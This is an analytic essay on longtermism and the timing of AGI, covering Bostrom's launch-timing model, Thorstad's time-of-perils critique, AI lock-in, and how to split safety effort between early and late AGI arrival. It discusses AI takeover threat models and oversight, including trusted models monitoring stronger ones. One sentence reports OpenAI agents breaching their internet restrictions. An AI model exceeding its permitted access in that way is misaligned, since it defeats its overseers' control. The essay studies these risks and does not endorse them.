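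Even then, he noted that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, since those people might die of old age while they waited. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that balance. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, in this case ordinary mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day.

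In the simplest version of his model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes wrong, everyone dies. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with probability x of disaster raises life expectancy if

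(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. If P(t) is the risk of disaster after a wait of t years, a person's expected remaining years are

L(t) = 40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 e^(−t/40) (1 − P(t))

The first part counts the years before the launch. The second counts the years after it, which only those who survive both the wait and the launch will enjoy. The best delay is the t that makes L largest:

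| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Each year of waiting lowers the risk by a share of what remains. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 18%, so two more people in every hundred would survive the launch. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. Waiting therefore also loses two people in every hundred, so there is little reason to wait longer.

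The best delay before launching superintelligence also depends on other assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years if people value each year of life 3% less than the year before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it returns to zero. The old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can study that system directly. The best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

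Someone who counts future generations can apply the same reasoning and get a very different answer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and the usable future lasts a billion years, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than about one part in a billion. That remains true for about 160 years, compared with the eight months given by Bostrom's model for existing people.

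The longtermist would wait less time if humanity could die out from some other cause in the meantime. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the benefit of another year's safety work no longer exceeds the risk of another year's exposure to other catastrophes. If that risk is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would end it, the wait falls from 160 years to about 29. This is still far longer than eight months, because the longtermist counts a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction against waiting, while Bostrom's model counts the 2.5% of people who die each year from any cause.

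The short delays also depend heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would fall from 97% to 33%. In the example with a 20% risk, the best delay would grow from eight months to almost 11 years. Someone who doubts that AI will cure ageing therefore has much less reason to hurry, even if they care only about people alive today.

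In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future people, what existing people want, and whether they consent. He thinks most people would be appalled to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for a substantial chance that AI kills everyone. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to justify risking humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality.

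Bostrom replies that he endorses this view only as one part of a more plausible one, and the paper states that its analysis does not by itself support any policy. That is a fair defence of the paper, but a mixed view would probably justify much more caution than the model does. Eight billion people living 1,400 years each would live about 10¹³ years in total. On the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, living 70 years each, the total is about 600 times as large. Anyone who gives a year of a future person's life even a six-hundredth of the weight of a year of a present person's life would have as much reason to prevent extinction for the sake of future people as for the sake of everyone now alive.

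## Whether a nearer AGI strengthens the longtermist case

Fear of AGI can be justified without longtermism. Longtermists also claim that people today can make a large and lasting difference to future centuries. A nearer AGI supports that claim only if what people do about AI in the next few years will still matter long after they die.

### Whether the present is unusually influential

Derek Parfit believed that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people act wisely over the next few centuries. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, distinguishes this hinge claim from strong longtermism. Someone could think that long-run effects matter most but that people in the year 2500 will have better chances to influence them. Longtermists often held both views, however, and MacAskill had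 the impression that many of those he knew put the probability of the hinge claim above 30%.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that we are not. He measures a period's influence by how much good a unit of resources can be expected to do if spent directly in that period rather than invested for later. Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, identifies two arguments in MacAskill's paper.

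One argument treats the people alive today as a random sample of everybody who will ever live. On the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, today's eight billion are fewer than one in 10,000. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴, they are about one in a hundred trillion. So before looking at any evidence, we should think it very unlikely that the most influential people ever are alive now. In a passage quoted in *Are we living at the 'hinge of history'?* (2020), MacAskill adds that anybody who concludes otherwise should suspect their own reasoning. The other argument is that people's influence has grown over history and will probably go on growing.

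Mogensen criticises both arguments, and treating us as a random sample has an obvious weakness. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, we already know that we are atypical, because we live extraordinarily early. Only about 100 billion people have been born so far, and a random draw from all people would have about a one in ten trillion chance of picking one of them. Early people can also influence the future in a way that later people cannot, because nobody will live later if the early ones die out. A sceptic can still reply that our early position is a reason to expect a short future, but that would undermine longtermism in a different way.

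*Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* also describes the argument that we live at the hinge of history because economic growth cannot continue at today's rate, which makes the present a rare period of fast change. MacAskill replies that, on this argument, the most important time could fall anywhere in the next few thousand years. Fast change might even make longtermists less influential by making planning harder.

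If AGI is the event that decides humanity's future, forecasts of AGI narrow those few thousand years to a few decades. But progress since GPT-4 has done little to change the odds of AGI this century. Forecasters gave AGI a 75 to 85% chance by 2100 in the 2022 tournament and 80% in the 2026 panel, though the questions differed. On any of these forecasts, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will settle the long-run future should put the chance of this happening before 2100 at roughly 40%. The main change is that the people in charge when AGI arrives may be those working today rather than their grandchildren. Changing the 50% estimate would require evidence about what AGI would do, which its arrival date does not provide.

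The longtermist case also doesn't require the present to be the most influential time ever. That question matters most for deciding whether to spend resources now or save them. Longtermists can justify acting now if it does more good than the alternatives.

### How constant risk shrinks the future

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that people who think existential risk is very high have a weaker case for the overwhelming importance of reducing it. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model that Toby Ord devised. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

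V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, with no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

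fr × v/r = fv

When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove, but humanity is also more likely to die of something else soon afterwards, and these two effects cancel out exactly. If v, the value of one century, is set at 1, halving either a 20% risk or a 2% risk gains 0.5, or half a century's worth of value.

This greatly changes the result of Greaves and MacAskill's example, in which a billion dollars lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity survives another five centuries on average, so the money adds 0.00005 of a century. For eight billion people, that is about 40 million years of life, or some 570,000 lives of 70 years, at around $1,750 each. Spending on AI then does about twice as much good as spending on bednets, instead of 4,000 times as much.

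Thorstad tries several ways to restore the larger figure. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth gains 4.5 centuries. If value stays constant, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only five-ninths of a century. Neither gain is close to astronomical.

The time of perils hypothesis does strengthen the longtermist case. It holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect about 10,000 more. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, which adds 1,000 expected centuries, or 2,000 times the gain under constant risk.

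The table gives the gain from halving this century's 20% risk, measured in centuries like this one. The gain depends on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk falls afterwards.

| Centuries of high risk, including this one | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 41 | 410 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 14 | 135 |
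| 20 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If AGI would end the danger, the case for longtermism is much stronger when AGI is one century away than when it is twenty centuries away. But whether it arrives in 2030 or 2060 matters little, because both dates fall in the top row of the table. Ending a 20%-a-century risk thirty years sooner would improve humanity's chance of survival by only about 7%. Even that benefit assumes the danger comes from something other than AGI. If AGI is the danger, an earlier arrival just leaves less time to prepare.

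### Whether AGI could end the time of perils

Thorstad is unconvinced by the ways the danger might end without AI. Ord hopes humanity will become wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that a country with a twentieth of the world's people already has a twentieth of the world's reason to prevent extinction, so uniting all countries would make the problem at most 20 times as important to that country's leaders. But risk has to fall 2,000-fold for the gain of 1,000.

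In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk. Most of the risk that worries longtermists comes from new technology.

*High risk, low reward* deliberately leaves out the argument that AI could end the danger. Several people make that argument in the comments on Thorstad's forum version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. One suggests that superhuman AI is a one-off risk, because if it does not destroy humanity, any later hostile AI will face an opponent of similar ability with a head start. Another expects AI to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, and expects cheap detection and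 sterilisation to stop engineered pandemics.

The one-off argument depends heavily on who controls AI. If one well-behaved system or a stable alliance is far ahead, it might be able to stop every later threat. But if several rival states have AGI of similar strength, AGI could begin a more dangerous period, in which each new generation of AI is dangerous in a new way and AI scientists invent new weapons faster than anybody can defend against them.

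A longtermist does not have to be sure that AGI will end the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it makes later risk 1 in 10,000 a century, and a 90% chance that risk stays at 20% forever. Halving this century's risk still gains about 100 centuries on average:

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 100

This is a strong reply to Thorstad, since few people could justify being almost certain that lasting safety is impossible. But the calculation assumes that this century is equally dangerous in both cases. A commenter warns against combining the large risk reductions possible in one kind of world with the enormous future of another. For example, AI might end the danger only if it is easy to control, in which case this century's risk might be 1%. Halving that risk would gain 50 centuries instead of 1,000, and the average gain would fall from 100 to about 5.

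### The argument against an intelligence explosion

An AI system is more likely to become powerful enough to end the danger, or to end humanity, if it improves much faster than its rivals. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that this is improbable. The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the average person. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

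- A claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. By 2014, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971.
- A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's work becomes instantaneous and the rest does not change, the program runs only ten times as fast.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit growth.
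- Exponential growth in computing power has produced, at best, steady linear gains in areas such as chess and weather prediction.

Progress since then has weakened the last reason most. Thorstad asked defenders of the hypothesis for a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and found that nobody had yet offered a plausible one. Less than a year later, METR published such a measure, the time horizon. Thorstad also noted that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so a thousandfold increase would take about three years, although the length of a software task is not the same as intelligence.

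The points about ideas and bottlenecks have held up better. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is good evidence that AI can contribute to its own improvement. But a doubling is well within the example's tenfold limit, and nobody has yet seen the speed-up continue through many rounds. An intelligence explosion is therefore still a forecast, though very low confidence in one is harder to defend than it was in 2024.

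Thorstad accepts that AI might threaten humanity without an intelligence explosion, but argues that people who believe this must still explain how AI could dominate the world when its rivals have time to react, how it could be powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, and why safety work is urgent. The urgency needs explaining because safety research on today's systems may not apply to later ones, and later generations will be richer and better informed.

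Short timelines are a good answer to the question of urgency, but they do not help much with the other two. They also leave longtermists with an awkward trade-off, because AGI is less likely to end the time of perils if progress is slower and more evenly shared. Someone who argues that AI is dangerous without assuming an intelligence explosion may have to give up part of the argument that preventing the danger has astronomical value.

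### Effects that fade or point the wrong way

Even if AGI will shape the far future, people today may be unable to tell which actions would improve it. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) distinguishes two versions of this worry. In the simple version, helping an old woman across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator, but not helping her might do so just as easily. The two possibilities cancel out, so Greaves thinks they should not affect the decision.

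In complex cases, we have specific reasons to expect particular long-run effects, but those reasons conflict and do not cancel out. A grant for AI safety research might prevent a takeover. It might also help a company sell a more powerful model sooner, or make AI obedient enough to be useful to a dictator. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh these effects against each other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction and concludes that the problem is even worse than she thinks.

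Short timelines make the first part of this chain easier to predict. A donor in 2026 knows far more than a donor in 2006 about which companies, governments and kinds of AI are likely to matter. But the effects after AGI arrives are as hard to predict as ever.

Another worry is that good effects will wash out, because they fade or later events undo them. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health spending in poor countries gains about 10,000 years of healthy life, while spending to reduce existential risk raises the chance that humanity still exists in a thousand years by a small amount p.

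The second benefit lasts until a "nullifying event", which has a constant yearly rate r. This could be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway. It could also be the rise of another intelligent species, which would have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out. The chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−rt). If humanity stays on Earth and each year is worth w, the expected gain is roughly

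p × w × ∫ e^(−rt) dt ≈ pw/r

Tarsney deliberately sets p very low, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that if everybody on Earth worked on survival for a thousand years, the chance of success would rise by only one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that work. With w at six billion healthy years, spending on existential risk does more good only if nullifying events happen less than once in about 80 million years, which is a very demanding condition.

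Tarsney's other model is more favourable to longtermism. If people start settling other stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Spending on existential risk then has the higher expected value if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years.

The assumption about p matters just as much. In Greaves and MacAskill's AI example, $1 million lowers the risk by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. If we use that number and ignore other dangers during the first thousand years, spending on AI wins even on Earth, as long as nullifying events happen less often than about once every 170 years. A nearer AGI might raise p, because researchers can now study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones, or lower it, because they have less time.

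When Tarsney allows for uncertainty about r and about whether people will settle other stars, longtermism does better on average. But on some plausible views, its advantage comes almost entirely from tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Someone who refuses to base their priorities mainly on such chances can reject longtermism without disputing any of the facts.

### How AGI could make effects last

AGI might keep the effects of present actions from fading over time. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make extreme kinds of lock-in technically possible, because institutions built on it could preserve detailed values perfectly and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

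Past regimes changed because rulers died, successors had other ideas, officials disobeyed or rivals invaded. AGI could remove these causes in four steps:

1. **Record the values.** A written constitution leaves a great deal to later judges. An AI system that reasons as the founders did could apply their values to cases they never imagined.
2. **Keep exact copies.** Suppose an institution stores three copies of the system and compares them regularly, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point between checks. If the errors are independent, a majority vote fails about three times in a million. With five copies it fails about once in 100 million.
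3. **Let AI run the institution.** AI officials would not age or retire, and the institution could replace any that began to change their goals with a fresh copy.
4. **Keep out rivals.** The institution would need enough economic and military power to defeat coups, invasions and hostile AI. One country might win that power, or the leading powers might agree to share it.

In Tarsney's model, a successful lock-in would make r very small, and r affects the result more than anything else. If the institution also kept humanity safe, it would end the time of perils.

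The argument has several weak points. Before *AGI and lock-in* appeared, Karnofsky had named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his series arguing that this might be the most important century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. Riedel, whose informal notes he cited, later co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*, but that paper is about whether lock-in is feasible and can't establish how likely it is.

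The first and third steps require AI that reliably keeps the goals its makers intended. In 2026 OpenAI could not always keep its agents within their internet restrictions, which is easier than guaranteeing their values for a million years. If developers never solve this problem, AI might still lock in goals that nobody chose.

The fourth step may be even harder. Rival powers would have to agree on a permanent arrangement, or one would have to defeat the others. Even if perfect copying kept a system's values unchanged, the system might interpret them differently in a world its makers could not foresee, so an outcome that looked permanent could still end.

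For lock-in to strengthen the longtermist case, what people do now would also have to affect which values are locked in. If the same values would have won anyway, supporting them makes no lasting difference. And lock-in makes it more important to know whether an action does good or harm. If a wonderful future and an equally terrible one were equally likely, preventing extinction would not benefit future people on average, but making the wonderful future more likely would.

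### Being right about AGI and being right about longtermism

Longtermists who took AGI seriously when most people thought it was decades away now look perceptive. Many forecasters now think Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was too low. Working on AI was reasonable even at 10%, but the progress since then is good evidence that longtermists had not exaggerated how soon AGI might come. Their claim that AGI threatens humanity's survival remains untested.

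Even if AGI is now near, longtermists' early attention to it does not show that longtermism is true. Longtermism gave people a reason to study an unlikely and distant danger before others did, but it did not predict how quickly language models would improve. Similarly, an astronomer who watches the sky for religious reasons may be the first to spot a comet. The discovery is evidence that the astronomer observed carefully, but it does not support the religion.

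Longtermism's first premise, that future people count morally, is an ethical claim, and no new AI model is evidence for or against it. The second premise, that there may be very many future people, depends partly on AI, which might help people settle other planets or kill everyone. A nearer AGI matters most to the third premise, that people alive today can affect how future lives go. If lock-in is possible and would happen within decades, that premise becomes much easier to believe.

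Even then, longtermism makes the most practical difference where the interests of present and future people diverge. This might happen if a government offered its citizens long, comfortable lives under a regime their descendants could never change.

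## How to divide effort between early and late arrival

A foundation that thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in 2035 might still do more good by spending more of its money on preparing for 2035, if it could change almost nothing before 2027 and a great deal before 2035.

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be the true one. The priority of preparing for a date depends on both factors:

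priority = probability of that date × leverage if that date is right

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out that people have paid far more attention to the probability than to the leverage. Many assume that leverage is highest if AGI comes soon, because few people are working on the problem and the danger of an AI takeover is greater. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

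- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first, and progress afterwards is very fast. Most governments and industries have barely adopted AI. People working on safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.
- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, perhaps through different companies or a government project, but China has a substantial chance of leading. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or above.
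- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, which may leave time to put large amounts of AI labour to work on safety.

### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

An effort can lower the chance of an AI takeover, or it can make the future better if no takeover happens. MacAskill and Taylor call these takeover impact and trajectory impact:

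takeover impact = cut in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = gain in the value of that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

The value of work on either problem depends on how well the other is handled. Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a small group then uses AI to seize power, and preventing such a coup achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway.

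For trajectory impact, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour preparing for 2045, mainly because they think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AGI comes late. Safety research will have grown by then, and slower progress gives developers more time to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. But today's models learn from human writing and so acquire a good understanding of human values, whereas later systems might learn in some other way that makes them harder to align.

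They are unsure whether people could improve the future more by starting from 2045. Researchers would understand the problems better by then, but they might have less influence. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies and would find it harder to reach the people running a government or Chinese project.

### How much the future is worth at each date

To compare takeover impact across dates, MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future if AI does not take over. They multiplied four probabilities, each assuming success on the previous ones. "Extreme concentration of power" means fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources.

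| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power having good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures, such as settling on values too early | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
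| Value of the future (published result) | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor's reasoning for the top row shows why the middle date does best. If AGI comes in 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a lead large enough to dominate the world, and the United States an 85% chance. A dominant China would bring extreme concentration of power about half the time, and a dominant United States 22% of the time. The total risk is therefore

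0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 ≈ 24%

By 2035 the risk of an American coup falls to 10%, because progress is slower and institutions are better prepared. But China's chance of dominance rises to 30%, and by 2045 it reaches 50%.

On these estimates, the future is worth 30 to 50% more if AGI comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55 to 90% more than if it comes in 2045. The 90% is probably too high, because Taylor's four inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16 instead of 0.14. Using 0.16, the future would be worth about 75% more if AGI came in 2035 than if it came in 2045.

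All the inputs are guesses, and Taylor calls several of them "illegible guesses". Concentration of power, the input with the clearest reasoning behind it, changes the comparison between 2027 and 2035 by less than a tenth. Most of the difference comes from people's values and later failures, where the evidence is weakest. MacAskill's figures for good enough values are less than a third of Taylor's at every date. Both admit that 2027 might have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day. Their ranking of the dates deserves little confidence, but their formula is still useful because it makes people notice when they are assuming that survival is worth the same whenever AGI arrives.

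On these figures, and leaving aside how likely each date is, preparing for 2027 is a better way to prevent a takeover than preparing for 2035 only if it cuts the risk by at least 29% more on Taylor's estimates, or 54% more on MacAskill's. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve this. Funders probably can't, because if AGI comes in 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and without time to train anyone, a funder could hardly spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. By 2035 a funder might also be able to pay for AI systems that work as researchers, which need no training and are available in any number. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035.

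### A worked example

Suppose a research group can prepare for AGI to arrive in either 2027 or 2035. If it prepares for the right date, it would cut takeover risk by 1.2 percentage points in 2027 or 1 point in 2035. The future without a takeover is worth 1 in the early case and 1.4 in the late one, so leverage is 1.2 for 2027 and 1.4 for 2035. The group should prepare for 2027 if it considers that date at least 1.17 times as likely as 2035.

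The November 2026 forecasts fall on both sides of that line. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, although in August the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. Mowshowitz is a little more doubtful, and Ege Erdil is much more so. The table expresses these views as rough probabilities. The 2035 figures are assumptions because none of the three forecasts gives a figure for that year.

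| View | Chance of 2027 | Chance of about 2035 | Score for 2027 | Score for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Lifland and colleagues | 50% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Close to Mowshowitz | 40% | 30% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Close to Erdil | 10% | 40% | 0.12 | 0.56 |

Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If there is a 30% chance that governments or companies postpone AGI from 2027 to about 2035, both probabilities in the top row become 35%, and the scores become 0.42 and 0.49. The late date now scores higher, even though the forecast of what is technically possible has not changed. The scores are equal if a slowdown is about 25% likely.

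A higher score shows where the next bit of effort does the most good, but it doesn't mean all effort should go there, because the best opportunities run out. If every doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the best split is in proportion to the scores. Preparing for 2027 would then get 68% of effort using the scores in the top row, and 18% using those in the bottom row.

How effort is already divided also matters. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival, which means giving it somewhat more weight than its probability warrants, from betting on it. Ord thinks governments and universities hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging. Ord wrote in March, and the autumn's forecasts make a heavy emphasis on early arrival easier to defend. Delaney suggests measuring how the field divides its effort, but nobody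 seems to have done so.

Delaney leans slightly towards preparing for early arrival, partly because it is easier to correct if it turns out to be a mistake. People who prepare for 2027 can change their plans in 2028 if AGI has not arrived, but people who prepare for 2035 cannot recover the lost years if it comes in 2027. The exception is work that can't be rushed, such as building a movement.

The right division of effort also depends on the overall level of danger. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well may believe that most of the remaining danger lies in an unusually early arrival, while someone who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster may prefer to prepare for later dates, when effort could still change the outcome.

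Delaney suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of arriving. That date is in the mid-2040s for the Forecasting Research Institute panel, between 2031 and 2038 for Ord, and in 2027 for Lifland and colleagues. The rule therefore does little to help people with different forecasts agree on a date to plan for.

### Giving now or saving

Some longtermists used to argue that donors should give very little for now. Trammell (2020) concluded in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

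Philip Trammell, an economics researcher at Oxford, explained the reasoning in a podcast interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Most people would rather have money now than later, so they will wait only if they earn a return. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live can earn the same return and doesn't mind waiting. The US stock market has returned about 7% a year after inflation over the past century. At that rate money doubles roughly every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a century.

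The argument depends on several conditions:

- Investments must grow faster than the cost of doing good.
- The fund must survive. Trammell gives the example of waqfs, Islamic charitable trusts that came to own perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the economy in places such as Egypt, until expropriation and the First World War put an end to many of them.
- Later trustees must keep to the donor's purpose, or improve on it.
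- Opportunities at least as good as today's must come along later.

If AGI is near, the last condition may not hold, and investments have much less time to grow. Trammell accepted that if transformative AI is coming within a decade or so, it offers an "important and fleeting opportunity" to spend. If it is further away, Trammell thought the case could favor either spending now or continuing to invest.

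A simple calculation shows roughly where the balance lies. Suppose investments earn 7% a year, the cost of doing good rises by 2% a year, and AGI has a yearly chance h of arriving and making savings useless. Waiting a year multiplies the good a donor can do by

(1 − h) × 1.07 / 1.02

This is greater than 1 only if h is below about 4.7%.

| Forecast | Implied chance of AGI per year | Effect of waiting one year |
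|---|---|---|
| Expert panel: 20% by 2039 | 1.7% | 3% more good |
| Ord: 20% within five years | 4.4% | Almost none |
| Lifland and colleagues: at least 50% by the end of 2027 | About 50% | About 48% less good |

On the panel's forecast, saving is still slightly better than spending now. But the cost of AI safety work may rise by more than 2% a year as other funders take the best opportunities, which would remove that advantage. In favor of saving, Trammell noted that AI might raise investment returns or give donors much better things to buy, in which case savings would still be useful.

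*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model. A single funder divides money between safety research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most when the world is partly ready, and little when it is very unready or almost fully ready. The table gives the share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

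| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Funders concerned about AI were then spending at most 3% a year, so according to the model they should have spent faster, even if they expected AGI in 2050. Reserves were also useful in the model, because the value of the whole strategy rose by 56% if a clear warning came a year before AGI and funders could spend a fifth of their money in that year. Surprisingly, the prospect of such a warning increased how much they should spend beforehand.

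The recommended percentages are fragile. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admits spending "at least five minutes" on each, and sometimes only that long. The model mostly ignores research that other people would do anyway, which matters a great deal if AGI is decades away. Its estimate of the money available also counted $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month.

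Donors who hold shares in AI companies run a similar risk today. MacAskill and Taylor think those shares are most useful if AGI comes early, because over a longer wait the market could crash or rivals could overtake the current leaders. A donor saving for 2035 should therefore probably hold other investments too.

### Research that people may not have time to finish

Some safety research could take people decades, such as work on the basic theory of how an intelligent agent should make decisions. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that this work is worth continuing even if AGI is two years away, because AI systems might finish it. A half-developed theory gives people something definite to ask those systems to pursue, so they can rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

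Some commenters on the essay object that an AI company has to be willing to spend computing power on the theory, and it may not be if its leaders have never taken the idea seriously. Another comment replies that outside researchers could use publicly available models. That reply is weaker now that OpenAI has used a stronger, unreleased model to tackle Navier–Stokes, because outsiders may not have access to the best models for research when they need them.

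Another commenter thinks short timelines still reduce the value of slow research by a factor of about ten, because time spent on theory could be spent testing existing systems. The argument also depends on people being able to trust the AI that finishes the work, which is the problem the research was meant to solve. Theorists also have a motive to believe their work remains useful.

The essay makes a reasonable case for continuing some slow research, but researchers should change what they do first. One commenter cites research on ageing, where measurements taken over many years will still be valuable to an AI because even a very intelligent one can't go back and collect them. In AI safety, the closest equivalent may be working out how people could check an AI's proposed solution. Large engineering projects can wait, since AI will probably soon do them much more cheaply.

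### Training, policy and plans for both dates

Training and other projects that take years to produce results may finish too late. If the probability of that is q, a project that does finish in time must do 1/(1 − q) times as much good as a quick one for the two to have equal expected value. Ord applies similar reasoning to a book that takes five years. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so it must be 1.25 times as good as the alternative. If the chance is three in four, it must be four times as good.

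Slow projects can pass even the harder test. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks it has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. Few projects grow like that. In general, Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for early AGI. In August 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median was still 2038, but that he could not rule out AI able to take over the world within nine months.

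People with the same forecast should make different choices. An employee of a leading AI company can affect what happens in 2027, while a 16-year-old almost certainly can't and should prepare for a later arrival. The table compares some options, using the judgements of Delaney and of MacAskill and Taylor where available.

| Option | AGI by the end of 2027 | AGI around 2035 | AGI around 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
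| Better safety rules inside today's leading AI companies | Very useful | Less useful if other companies lead | Probably little use |
| Plans that rely on existing safety techniques | Very useful | May be out of date | Probably out of date |
| US federal policy | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Supporting candidates for junior political office | Too late | Useful, as they may have risen | Useful |
| Outreach to school and university students | Mostly too late | Useful | Useful |
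| Building up AI safety research in China | Little time to work | Useful | Very useful |

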